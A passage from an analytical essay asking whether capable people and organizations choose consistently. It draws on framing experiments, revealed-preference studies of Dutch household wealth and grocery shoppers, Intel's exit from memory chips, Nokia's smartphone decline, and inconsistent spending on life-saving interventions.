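This explanation weakens much of the evidence from cases where people rate a single thing described by a good or a bad proportion, such as beef that is "75 percent lean" or "25 percent fat". It also weakens the evidence from the cancer study, at least for the patients and students. It explains the physicians' choices less well, because a physician who knows the usual results of surgery would learn little from a researcher's choice of words, although not all 424 would have known the figures for lung cancer. The subjects were also comparing two treatments.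 If the summary described both in terms of dying, the hint that mortality was unusually high applied to radiation as well, and it is unclear why the wording would have made surgery lose more of its appeal.

Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether leaked information matters in the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, they gave people complete descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording does hint at what the speaker favors. But nearly everyone described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die, whereas each version of the original problem used only one kind of term. For leaked information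 to explain a student's choice, the student would also need a reason to follow the presumed opinion of whoever wrote the questionnaire.

The objection is weakest against experiments that involve no choice between positive and negative wording. In one, Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game began, players had to choose whether they would receive a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45 if they got past this stage. Of 85 people, 74 percent chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. These are the same odds, since 25 percent of 80 percent is 20 percent, but only 42 percent chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real, by drawing a ball from a bag with known contents, so the description could not have revealed any hidden fact about the odds. The pair of decisions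 that cost students $10 is equally hard to explain as a sensible reading of the speaker's intentions.

Sher and McKenzie's argument therefore rules out a good part of the evidence for incoherence, including some of the examples closest to everyday life. The remaining evidence is still enough to show that intelligent people choose inconsistently.

### How doctors manage anyway

The physicians lacked consistency of choice in one respect, but nothing in the cancer study suggests that they lacked a lasting goal or would have treated patients badly. Physicians make difficult decisions well enough for medicine to work, perhaps partly because wording matters most when the options are close. In the disease problem, both programs lead to 400 expected deaths, so switching between them doesn't change the expected number of deaths. When one option is obviously better, as in the combined bets, wording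 has little effect on the choice. The danger is in cases where one treatment is better for a patient, but not obviously so.

Medicine also has practices that keep a single description from deciding such cases. Treatment guidelines set the recommendation for a typical patient in advance, and the people who write them have time to look at deaths and survivals together. If their own wording misleads them, they at least make the same mistake for everyone, though it may still do harm. A second opinion protects less if the second doctor reads the same summary as the first. It works better when the doctors start from different descriptions. For example, when a surgeon and a radiation specialist discuss a case and each presents the results in terms that favor their own treatment, everyone in the room can see the conflict.

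McNeil and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of making physicians and patients aware of the effect. Awareness alone may not do much, since a doctor who knows about framing can still miss it when she has only one summary to read. It would help more if it led hospitals to print the chances of living and of dying side by side.

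## Consistency of choice and household wealth

If inconsistency holds people back, people who choose more consistently should do better in life. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested this by scoring more than a thousand Dutch adults for consistency and comparing the scores with their household wealth. People with higher scores tended to have wealthier households. How much we can learn about consistency from this result depends on what the score measures.

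### Revealed preference

The score comes from revealed preference theory, which infers what people prefer from what they buy. *GARP for Kids* traces the theory to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 that economists could study rational choice from observable data without measuring utility.

Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on pasta and rice, and the two prices swap in the second week:

| | Pasta, per pack | Rice, per pack | Basket she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
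|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 pasta, 4 rice | $20 | $19 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 6 pasta, 7 rice | $20 | $16 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had $1 left, so by buying the first she reveals that she prefers it. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had $4 left, but she buys the second. If she always prefers more food to less, no single ranking of baskets can produce both choices.

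The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. If her choices rank basket i above basket j, directly or through a chain, then basket i must cost at least as much as basket j at the prices she faces when she buys j:

pʲ · xʲ ≤ pʲ · xⁱ

Here pʲ · xⁱ is the cost of basket i at the prices of week j. The shopper breaks the rule because she chooses the first basket over the second in week 1, yet buys the second when the first is $4 cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced it. The axiom doesn't restrict what people value, so a person with very strange tastes can satisfy it.

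GARP gives only a pass or a fail. To grade the failures, economists use the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far every budget must shrink before the violations vanish. Let e be the fraction of each budget that remains. The week 1 choice reveals a preference only if the shrunken budget still covers the second basket, so e × $20 must be at least $19, and e at least 0.95. For week 2, e × $20 must be at least $16, and e at least 0.80. The conflict needs both choices, so it disappears once e falls below 0.95:

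Index = max(19/20, 16/20) = 0.95

A score of 1 means no violations. The shopper falls short by 0.05, which represents the share of her spending that she wasted. If she really prefers the second basket, her mistake was in week 1, when she spent $20 on something worse than she could have had for $19. If she really prefers the first, her mistake was in week 2 and cost her $4. The index assumes the cheaper mistake, which wasted $1 out of $20. Choi and colleagues describe the gap between the score and 1 as an upper bound on the share of income a person wastes, but this is true only if the person made the cheaper mistake.

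### The Dutch experiment

The participants belonged to the CentERpanel, a weekly internet survey of more than 2,000 households designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The 1,182 adults who completed the experiment each made 25 choices. In each round, the participant picked a position on a line on a graph, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. For example, one line in the instructions allowed 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, Choi and colleagues paid each person for one randomly chosen round, at one euro for every four points.

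The slope of the line works like a pair of prices, since it sets how many red points a person gains by giving up a blue one. Choices can be perfectly consistent whether a person is very cautious and always splits the points equally, or doesn't mind risk and always puts everything in the account that offers more points.

Consistency scores averaged 0.881. Silverman (2015), a member of the team, reports a median of 0.930, with a tenth of participants scoring 0.676 or below. About 23 percent had no violations. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, so most real people were far more consistent than chance but somewhat short of perfect. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 rounds, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

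With other characteristics held constant, people over 50 scored about 0.05 lower than those under 35. The lowest income group scored 0.033 below the highest, people with little education 0.026 below those with the most, and women 0.024 below men. These differences are small compared with those within each group. Together, the characteristics Choi and colleagues recorded explain about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

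### The link with wealth

Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth with the consistency score of the member most involved in its finances. They measured wealth as savings, investments, property and business assets minus debts, excluding pensions. The main analysis covers 517 households and controls for income, education, occupation, age, sex, partner and children. A score one standard deviation (about 0.14) higher was associated with 18 percent more wealth. In other versions of the analysis, the figure was between 15 and 19 percent.

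By the same estimates, households with a third more income have about this much extra wealth. The uncertainty is large, as the standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 33 percent. The main analysis uses logarithms, so it leaves out 74 households with negative wealth. When Choi and colleagues included such households by using plain euros, one standard deviation more consistency went with about €14,000 more wealth, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

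Housing may be part of the explanation. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own their home, and Dutch tax law strongly favors owning over renting. They also kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts, though the evidence for this is weaker.

### Why consistency may not be the cause

Choi and colleagues conclude that their test measures a general decision-making ability that affects wealth. Their main argument is that the link between consistency and wealth hardly changed when they controlled for income in 2004 and 2006, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness on a personality test, or how long people expected to live. If some hidden trait were producing the link, they reason, controlling for variables related to that trait should have weakened it.

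The argument depends on which variables the panel measured and how well. The panel had no full intelligence test, but some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12 percent more wealth, and including the test somewhat reduced the estimate for consistency. A longer test might have reduced it further. Causation could also run the other way, since people with money to manage get practice at dividing it between accounts. Finally, the wealth figures come from a questionnaire. Someone who clicks carelessly through 25 graphs may also forget to list a savings account, and would then look both inconsistent and poor.

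One result fits the causal story badly. Because the two accounts are equally likely to pay, putting more points in the more expensive one is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Choi and colleagues computed a stricter score that also penalizes this mistake, which lowered the average to 0.733. If the experiment measures decision-making skill, avoiding such an obvious mistake should count as skill too. But after accounting for the ordinary score, they found no evidence that the stricter one helped to predict wealth. They suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why consistency in a strange preference should be associated with wealth as much as consistency in a sensible one.

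### How well the score measures a person

If consistency of choice is a trait that makes people richer over decades, the same person should score similarly when tested twice. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. They used a statistic, with a maximum of 1, that gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. By the usual standards, a value below 0.5 is poor and a value of at least 0.75 is good.

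In the Dutch data, scores from two halves of each person's choices had a correlation of 0.503. A full set of 25 choices should be more reliable than half a set, and the standard correction for length gives about 0.67, though it may not suit this index well. In the researchers' own experiments, people divided money with their best friend at varying exchange rates. Among the 97 who came back after five months, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.511. Correlations were lower, between 0.07 and 0.41, when the same people did the same task in different formats, such as a graph and a slider.

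Nitsch and colleagues think the likely reason is that participants differed too little in consistency. Most were highly consistent, so small fluctuations were enough to change their ranking. Using a person's first score to predict their second was about half as accurate as guessing the group average.

Careless errors don't seem to be the main cause of inconsistency. When Nitsch and colleagues let the returning participants revise some of their choices, average consistency fell slightly. Either participants did not notice the conflicts between their choices or they did not mind them. Researchers disagree about whether people want to be consistent at all, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) finds that critics were right to suspect bias in an earlier experiment on the question. Dembo, an economist, also argues that the index lacks basic robustness properties that statisticians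 expect of a measure of error.

It is hard to say how this affects the wealth result. Random noise in a score usually weakens its link with anything else, so the true link could be stronger than 18 percent. But with a noisy score and only a few hundred households, chance can also make a small effect look large. A second experiment on the same panel had estimated how often each person chose at random, which ought to be nearly the same trait, yet Choi and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.178 between the two measures. Both were associated with greater wealth, so each may capture something useful, but they are unlikely to be measuring a single trait of consistency.

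### When inconsistent people earn more

Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistent people earned more, and its details help explain that result. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, gave 881 Canadians 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices involving risk. They classified 758 people as inconsistent over time and 553 as violating expected utility theory.

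To test consistency over time, participants chose five times between $65 today and a larger sum, up to $75.83, in a month. They then made the same five choices with both dates moved a year later. Someone who will not wait a month now, but will wait the extra month when both dates are far off, counts as inconsistent. Of the 579 people who changed their answers, 42.5 percent accepted every offer to wait once the first payment was a year away. The most common pattern among everyone else was to refuse every offer to wait.

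This experiment paid people more for waiting, so a person who never waited earned the least possible and a person who sometimes waited earned more. Inconsistent people came out ahead because most of the consistent people were always impatient or always afraid of risk. In a group of consistently patient people, inconsistency would have lowered earnings. Berg and colleagues illustrate the general point with a man who spends his whole paycheck on a party every payday and becomes inconsistent only when he starts to save.

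People who were inconsistent about time also earned more on the risky choices, which is harder to explain in this way because those choices involved no waiting. People who refuse every delay may also refuse most gambles, but the difference in earnings remained after controls for risk. Berg and colleagues suggest that flexible people adapt better, but their data cannot show whether this is true.

The experiment conflicts with the Dutch one less than it seems to, because the two teams define inconsistency differently. Someone who prefers $65 today to $75.83 in a month, but $75.83 in thirteen months to $65 in twelve, can still have a single stable ranking of dated payments. These preferences break a rule about how such a ranking should treat delay, but GARP doesn't include that rule.

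A different objection to the count of people who violate expected utility theory is that most of it comes from a test that someone maximizing expected utility can fail. Of the 553 people, 422 were counted because they treated two gambles differently in one pair of questions. Each gamble paid $60 on average and was offered against a certain $60. The first was a coin toss for $120 or nothing, and the second was a coin toss for $80 or $40. Berg and colleagues hold that someone who refuses the first and accepts the second cannot be maximizing expected utility unless they are indifferent to risk. But suppose a person's utilities for $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 are 0, 40, 55, 75 and 90. The certain $60 is worth 55, the first gamble 0.5 × (0 + 90) = 45, and the second 0.5 × (40 + 75) = 57.5. This person maximizes expected utility by refusing the first gamble and accepting the second. These utilities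 are a little odd, but the theory allows them.

The smallest part of the study bears most directly on stable preferences. Berg and colleagues invited 156 people back after about six months to answer all 72 questions again, and those who changed their answers tended to earn more than those who repeated them exactly. Here, too, the benefit of changing an answer depends on how good the first one was.

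### Pumping money from grocery shoppers

Many households also choose inconsistently at the supermarket, where choices are more familiar than in a laboratory. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) examined two years of checkout records for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city in the early 1990s, and found that 396 of them violated GARP at least once.

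To judge how serious the violations were, they calculated what a trader could have made from them. In the pasta and rice example, the trader buys the shopper's first basket at week 2 prices for $16 and sells it to her at week 1 prices for $20. He buys her second basket at week 1 prices for $19 and sells it to her at week 2 prices for $20. The money pump index is his profit as a share of her spending:

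($4 + $1) / ($20 + $20) = 12.5%

The same shopper scores 0.95 on the efficiency index, which suggests a loss of only 5 percent. Echenique and colleagues explain that the efficiency index breaks a conflict at its weakest link and ignores the rest, while the money pump index adds up every link. The choice of definition also matters because the two kinds of money pump distinguished in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) correspond to different notions of utility maximization.

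For the real households, the index was typically about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. This overstates what they were likely to lose, because the trader is hypothetical and would have to buy at prices from a different month. The families may not have made mistakes either, since a household might buy more rice when it is expensive because it has guests.

Echenique and colleagues also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations, and could not rule out that they did. They acknowledge that their test is biased toward this result, so it is weak evidence that the shoppers were rational. The small size of the violations is better evidence that inconsistency cost the shoppers little money. Bouacida finds, in laboratory and shopping data, that most people's choices leave little ambiguity about which option they favor, which is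 compatible with these results.

Poorer, older and less educated households had more severe violations, as in the Dutch experiment. Two very different methods gave the same pattern, so the Dutch result is less likely to be due to participants' unfamiliarity with the graphs.

### Competence without full consistency

More than three-quarters of the Dutch participants violated GARP within 25 simple choices. They were ordinary adults, and the median household in the wealth data had a net worth of €93,000. If the 18 percent estimate is right and wholly causal, lowering a person's consistency by one standard deviation would reduce their household's wealth by about 15 percent. That disadvantage counts against the view of Arkes and colleagues that incoherence seldom harms anyone, but it is much smaller than one would expect if people needed consistency to manage a household at all.

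The studies give some support to the view that capable agents become more coherent. People who chose more consistently tended to have more education, higher incomes and higher scores on the reflection test, which is the opposite of what Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture would predict. However, these relationships are weak, and the studies measured consistency of choice rather than pursuit of a single goal.

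Dutch households also don't depend entirely on their own choices for retirement income. Nearly everyone has a public pension, and most workers have one from their employer too. Choi and colleagues left both out of their measure of wealth, so the 18 percent applies to the savings that households control themselves. An inconsistent saver still has an income in retirement, partly because the government and an employer made the largest saving decision for him.

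## Intel's exit from memory chips

A company can be inconsistent in a way that a single person cannot, because some of its people announce the strategy while others decide how to carry it out. In the early 1980s, the leaders of the chipmaker Intel still described it as a memory company, while managers below them were switching its factories to a different product. Robert Burgelman, a business scholar at Stanford, reconstructed the episode in *Fading Memories* (1994). Andrew Grove, Intel's president at the time, gave his own account in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996).

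In 1970 Intel introduced DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Its engineers also invented the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on one piece of silicon. Intel's annual sales grew from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980, according to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019). Intel tried to be first with a complex chip, charged a high price while nobody else could make it, and dropped the chip once rivals had copied it.

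This method didn't require efficient factories, and Intel didn't have them. In the 1970s, usually only 10 to 20 percent of the chips it made worked, and its machines stood idle about four-fifths of the time. Japanese firms built much better factories. By 1986 about 75 percent of their chips worked, compared with 60 percent of similar American chips, so they could undercut American prices and still make a profit. In *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Rumelt puts Intel's share of the DRAM market at over 80 percent in the 1970s and 2 to 3 percent by 1984.

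Intel's leaders were slower to change their view of the firm. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) reports that at the end of 1984 they still believed DRAMs were critical, though these chips were by then a minor part of Intel's sales. Research priorities reflected the same view. In a passage quoted in Rise With Drew's *Intel's Three-Year Struggle*, Grove recalls that microprocessors had a smaller and slower-growing market, so "we didn't stress their technological development as heavily". When the memory business began to fail, Intel put more ingenuity into it. In another passage, reprinted by Farnam Street, Grove says that Intel looked for a niche in the market, invented special-purpose memories and built memories with more advanced technology.

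### How the factories moved first

Production managers met every month to divide factory capacity among the products, using expected sales and gross margins calculated by the sales and finance departments. This description comes from a business blog, Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), but it agrees with Burgelman's account, in which the official rule was to maximize the margin per wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.

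With invented numbers, suppose a wafer costs $500 to process and holds either 200 good memory chips or 60 good microprocessors. If memory chips sell for $10 and microprocessors for $30, the margins are:

Memory: 200 × $10 − $500 = $1,500

Microprocessors: 60 × $30 − $500 = $1,300

The managers therefore use the wafer for memory chips. If a price war then cuts the price of a memory chip to $3, the same wafer earns only $100, and the managers use it for microprocessors instead. They can make this switch without having an opinion about what kind of company Intel should be.

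Burgelman claims that middle managers in effect took Intel out of DRAMs in 1983 and 1984 by following this rule. Demand for Intel's microprocessors contributed, because IBM had chosen one for the personal computer it introduced in 1981.

### The decision of 1985

Grove dates the turning point to the middle of 1985, after almost a year of "aimless wandering". SKMurphy's *Andrew Grove 1936-2016* (2022) reprints his account of the conversation. Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chairman and chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered at once, "He would get us out of memories." Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

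Even then Grove could hardly tell his colleagues that Intel should leave memory chips. When he became blunter he met more resistance, some of it covert, and Rise With Drew's *When Identity Becomes a Trap* quotes him as saying "we debated endlessly". Intel told its staff on October 10, 1985 that it was leaving DRAMs, according to an entry on the company's website reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. Earnings fell to one cent a share that year, and Intel lost $173 million in 1986. By 1992 it was the largest semiconductor manufacturer in the world.

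Grove's account credits two executives with facing a painful truth, while Burgelman's credits their subordinates, whose actions the executives later endorsed. Both can be right, since moving the factories did not by itself close the memory business or redirect its engineers. But the two sources are not fully independent, because Burgelman and Grove later wrote together. Their paper *Strategic Dissonance* argues that leaders can learn from a gap between what they intend and what their company does. This argument flatters Intel's leaders, who took years to notice such a gap.

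Lécuyer objects that both accounts leave out manufacturing. Intel's factories performed poorly across all products, and leaving memory did not fix them. From 1985 a new head of manufacturing, Craig Barrett, had the company adopt Japanese methods and make its factories identical, and by the early 1990s they were as productive as those of its main Japanese rivals. Moore and Grove also decided in 1985 to stop licensing other firms to make Intel's newest microprocessor, which gave Intel control of the price. Senior management made these decisions deliberately, so the capacity rule explains Intel's exit from memory better than its later success.

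### Three theories of inconsistent organizations

Richard Cyert and James March offered an explanation for this kind of inconsistency twenty years earlier, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treat a firm as a coalition of groups with different goals. The sales department wants to please customers and the factory wants steady production, and nobody works out how much steadiness to give up for happier customers. The firm gives each department its own problem to solve and attends to conflicting goals one at a time, so it may please customers this quarter and smooth production the next. It can do this because it usually has slack, meaning more resources than it needs to keep everyone cooperating.

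Intel's monthly meeting dealt with profit, while its leaders' speeches and research plans dealt with being a memory company. The two goals could coexist while there was money for both. The theory also predicts that they will conflict when this slack runs out, and Intel's argument over memory reached a crisis point as its earnings collapsed.

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) gives a more radical picture of organizations, such as universities, whose members have unclear preferences, don't fully understand how the organization works, and take part in decisions only some of the time. People arrive at a meeting with favorite problems and ready-made solutions, and what they decide depends heavily on which people, problems and solutions happen to be there. In the paper's computer simulations, organizations often made decisions without solving any problem,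 either because they acted before anyone raised one or because it had moved to another meeting.

Two parts of the Intel story fit: the origin of its microprocessors and the year of endless debate. Intel had been making microprocessors for minor uses and had not considered personal computers as a possible use, so it had a solution before it knew of the problem. The monthly capacity meetings, which did the most to move Intel out of memory chips, do not fit, because the same managers applied the same test each time.

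In *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), Henry Mintzberg and James Waters define a strategy as a pattern in what an organization does. A deliberate strategy is one the organization intended and then carried out, while an emergent strategy is a pattern that forms without such an intention or in spite of it. By this definition, Intel had a microprocessor strategy before its leaders knew it. But a pattern requires consistent actions over time, so an emergent strategy is still a kind of coherence.

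### Coherence in the capacity rule

Parts of Intel worked against one another. Its researchers were designing memory chips for factories that had less and less room to make them. If this counts as incoherence, then Intel was both very capable and incoherent, as the argument from people and firms requires.

Yet the capacity rule was about as consistent as a rule can be, because it ranked products by a single number and such a ranking can't be circular. The managers also followed the rule when it went against what their leaders believed. Burgelman thinks this prevented escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what has already been invested. Someone who believes that capable agents need coherence can therefore cite Intel as support, since the decisions that mattered most followed one stable criterion. The case shows that a firm can prosper while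 its actions contradict its stated strategy, but not that it can prosper without any consistent rule.

The rule alone could not have caused this. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a conference paper that simulates Burgelman's theory, points out that financial tests favor products that already make money. A new product loses money at first, so it has to survive on spare resources until it can pass the test. Giving it too much too early weakens the business that funds it, and giving it too little means it takes longer to become profitable. Intel's microprocessors had already passed this stage when the price of memory fell. Burgelman also concedes that Intel may have been lucky, because its factories could switch from memory to microprocessors fairly easily.

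It is hard to say how much the inconsistency hurt Intel. The company put research effort into a product in which it had almost no market share left, and its leaders lost most of a year. The 1986 loss is a poor measure of the harm, because the price war and Intel's bad factories would have hurt a more consistent company too. Burgelman suggests that leaving earlier would probably have gone worse, since the delay kept the change from happening too fast. That may be true, but it can't be tested, and it is easy to see merit in a delay once the company has recovered.

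### Nokia, which did not recover in phones

Business scholars study Intel's inconsistency partly because Intel survived it. Fewer people write memoirs about equally inconsistent firms that went bankrupt. A list of firms that omits these failures will therefore make inconsistency look safer than it is.

One well-documented failure is Nokia, the Finnish company that sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. Market shares changed as follows:

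| Share of smartphones | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| Apple | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

Nokia then replaced its chief executive, stopped developing its own phone software and eventually left the phone business. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) investigates why, using 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts.

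Nokia's managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had good specifications for it, so ignorance does not explain the company's slow response. The chief executive forwarded a warning about the lack of touch screens with the words "Please take action on this", and one manager remembered him raising the subject in every executive meeting. Yet Nokia did not launch its first high-end, touch-only phone to match the iPhone until October 2010.

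Vuori and Huy blame fear among Nokia's managers. Senior managers feared Apple and the shareholders, so they set tight deadlines without revealing how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared their superiors and colleagues more than Apple. They had seen or heard about senior managers shouting at people, and one director expected to lose his job unless he promised too much. Middle managers therefore hid bad usability test results, built demonstrations that faked progress, and waited for somebody else to mention a problem first. Senior managers, none of whom were software engineers, believed the good news and favored people who promised more. Meanwhile, Nokia moved staff from its operating systems to individual phones, and having so many phones fragmented the software.

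The interviews took place after the failure, when people could excuse bad work by blaming a frightening boss. Vuori and Huy tried to correct for this by asking people at different levels about the same events and by checking internal documents. They also showed their explanation to 23 of the interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. When they wrote to 331 former managers, 34 of the 37 who replied confirmed the main findings, though the 294 who didn't reply may have disagreed or had nothing to say.

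Nokia's leaders stated a more consistent goal than Intel's. They named the right product early and kept asking for it, while Intel's leaders stuck with the wrong one for years. So the match between stated strategy and the market doesn't explain why Intel adapted and Nokia did not.

The reliability of the information behind each decision explains more. Intel's managers divided capacity according to sales and margins, and a collapsing price is hard to hide. Nokia's leaders needed to know whether unfinished software would work, and the people who knew were afraid to say. There was fear at Intel too. The Los Angeles Times' *Fear and Go Far, Intel's Chief Executive Advises* reported in 1996 that Grove "strongly believes that fear has a role in the workplace". But he and Burgelman also held that leaders must listen to dissent. Stanford GSB (1996) traces the first hints that Intel should leave memory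 to managers who came back from Japan feeling that people there had derided them. That bad news reached Intel's leaders, though they took a long time to act on it.

The tasks also differed. Intel had a profitable second product and factories that could make it, while Nokia had to become good at a kind of software it had never mastered. Intel's rule might even have made Nokia's position worse, because a consistent rule helps only if it measures something that tracks what the firm needs. In 2007 Nokia's existing phones sold in huge numbers and a new touch-screen system would have earned nothing for years, so managers who assigned engineers by current margin would have kept them on the existing phones.

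Two firms are too few to show how often inconsistency ruins a company. Measuring that would require counting consistent and inconsistent firms, including the forgotten ones, and finding out how many of each survived. Not every memory company followed Intel's route. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies to Turn Adversity into Profits* compares Intel with Texas Instruments and with Micron Technology, which stayed in DRAMs and still makes them.

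Nokia later managed a radical change of its own, from phones to network equipment. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, credit this partly to people around the top managers who helped them contain their first emotional reactions. According to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, the board set new rules for how it and the managers talked to each other, asked for many options instead of one, and pressed managers to look at data that conflicted with their gut feelings. Since the company was the same, this supports the idea that honest reporting made the difference. But Nokia had run a network-equipment venture with Siemens since 2007, so this time, like Intel in 1985, it already had another business to move into.

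## Organizations that put different prices on the same thing

Intel's production managers ranked every product by margin per wafer, so they could compare any two uses of a factory. Many organizations instead let each department decide what a good result is worth. With the right figures, one can estimate how much they lose by doing this.

Suppose a city spends $6 million a year on preventing deaths, divided between road safety and clean air. Each department does its best projects first, so each further million saves fewer people. With invented numbers, the lives saved are:

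| | Road safety | Clean air |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 8 | 2 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 |

The city gives $2 million to roads and $4 million to clean air, which saves 48 people. The clean-air department's fourth million saves one person, while the road department can't afford a project that would save eight people for the same sum, at $125,000 each. If the city moves $1 million from air to roads, it saves eight people instead of one. If it moves another, it saves five instead of two. It should then stop, because both departments pay $200,000 per life at the margin, and a fifth million for roads would save fewer than five people. The city now saves 58 people with the same money. Under the original split, it was losing ten lives a year even without a trader to exploit it, which a money pump requires.

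### The hospital administrator

Yudkowsky uses a similar example to argue that effective agents must be consistent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and a long list of options:

- A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives (about $33,000 per life).
- A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves 1 life.
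- Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives ($100 per life).

Suppose Robert cares only about how many lives he saves, and he saves as many as his budget allows. An observer could find some price per life, such as $500,000, for which Robert took every cheaper option and rejected every more expensive one, even if he never had a price in mind. If no price fits his choices, he could have saved more people by moving money between options. The exception is an option that is cheap per life but costs more than his whole budget, which he may have to pass up.

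The argument also works if Robert values some lives more than others. He might save two children instead of eight old people, which implies that a child is worth at least four old people to him. If he elsewhere gives up one child to save two old people, no set of values fits both decisions. If he made the second trade twice, he would lose as many children as he had saved but save only four old people, so four more old people would die without any more children being saved.

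Yudkowsky took Robert from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects were angry with the administrator for even considering whether the transplant was worth the money. If the public reacts this way, a real administrator has a reason not to compare prices. The argument is about a hospital that already saves as many people as it can, and how far real institutions fall short of that is an empirical question.

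### The price of a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

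Health measures elsewhere also vary widely in how much health they gain per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions differ in effectiveness* (2023) reports World Health Organization data in which the median measure saves 7 years of healthy life per $1,000 (adjusted for local prices), while the best 2.5 percent save an average of 670.

This spread alone doesn't show that anyone is inconsistent. A buyer is inconsistent only if they pay for an expensive intervention while turning down an equally good cheap one. To find out what Americans were buying, Tammy Tengs and John Graham asked experts how much of the target population received each of the 185 interventions that had national figures (*The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, 1996).

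Tengs summarized the results in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank. The interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The most cost-effective selection would have saved 1,230,000 for the same money. In terms of people, this meant about 60,000 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before and spent $31.1 billion less. (The saving is larger than the budget, presumably because some interventions more than pay for themselves.)

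According to Tengs, whether Americans adopted an intervention was unrelated to its cost-effectiveness. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them went unscreened. Radiation controls at phosphorus refining plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and every plant had them. Screening the remaining newborns would have cost $45,000 and saved 192 years of life, while the same amount spent on the radiation controls saved about three days.

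### Money that nobody was spending

*Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, criticizes an earlier and equally influential table of 44 federal regulations by the government economist John Morrall. Many of the most expensive rules in the table never took effect, often because the agency had decided that they cost too much. Heinzerling argues that rejecting them is evidence of good judgment rather than waste. Morrall's method also made rules against slow-acting hazards look worse, because it reduced the number of lives saved by 10 percent for every year before the benefit arrived. He estimated that a limit on arsenic in workplaces would save 11.7 lives a year, but this adjustment cut the figure to about 0.35.

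She applied the objection to Tengs and Graham in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). Of their 185 interventions, 90 were environmental measures, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of these into effect. But Tengs had stated that the study assumed zero adoption for only 20 interventions. The study therefore assumed that someone was already paying for at least 59 environmental measures that no agency required. If nobody was, part of the $21.4 billion was not being spent and could not have been redirected to save lives elsewhere.

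Tengs explained that, according to experts she had consulted, firms may have adopted some controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per year of life saved when most of the benefit would go to other people. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs maintained that moving money to more cost-effective interventions would save more lives. Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) accepted that a study may include measures nobody has adopted, but objected to reallocating money nobody has spent. Tengs still hadn't said which measures she had counted as adopted.

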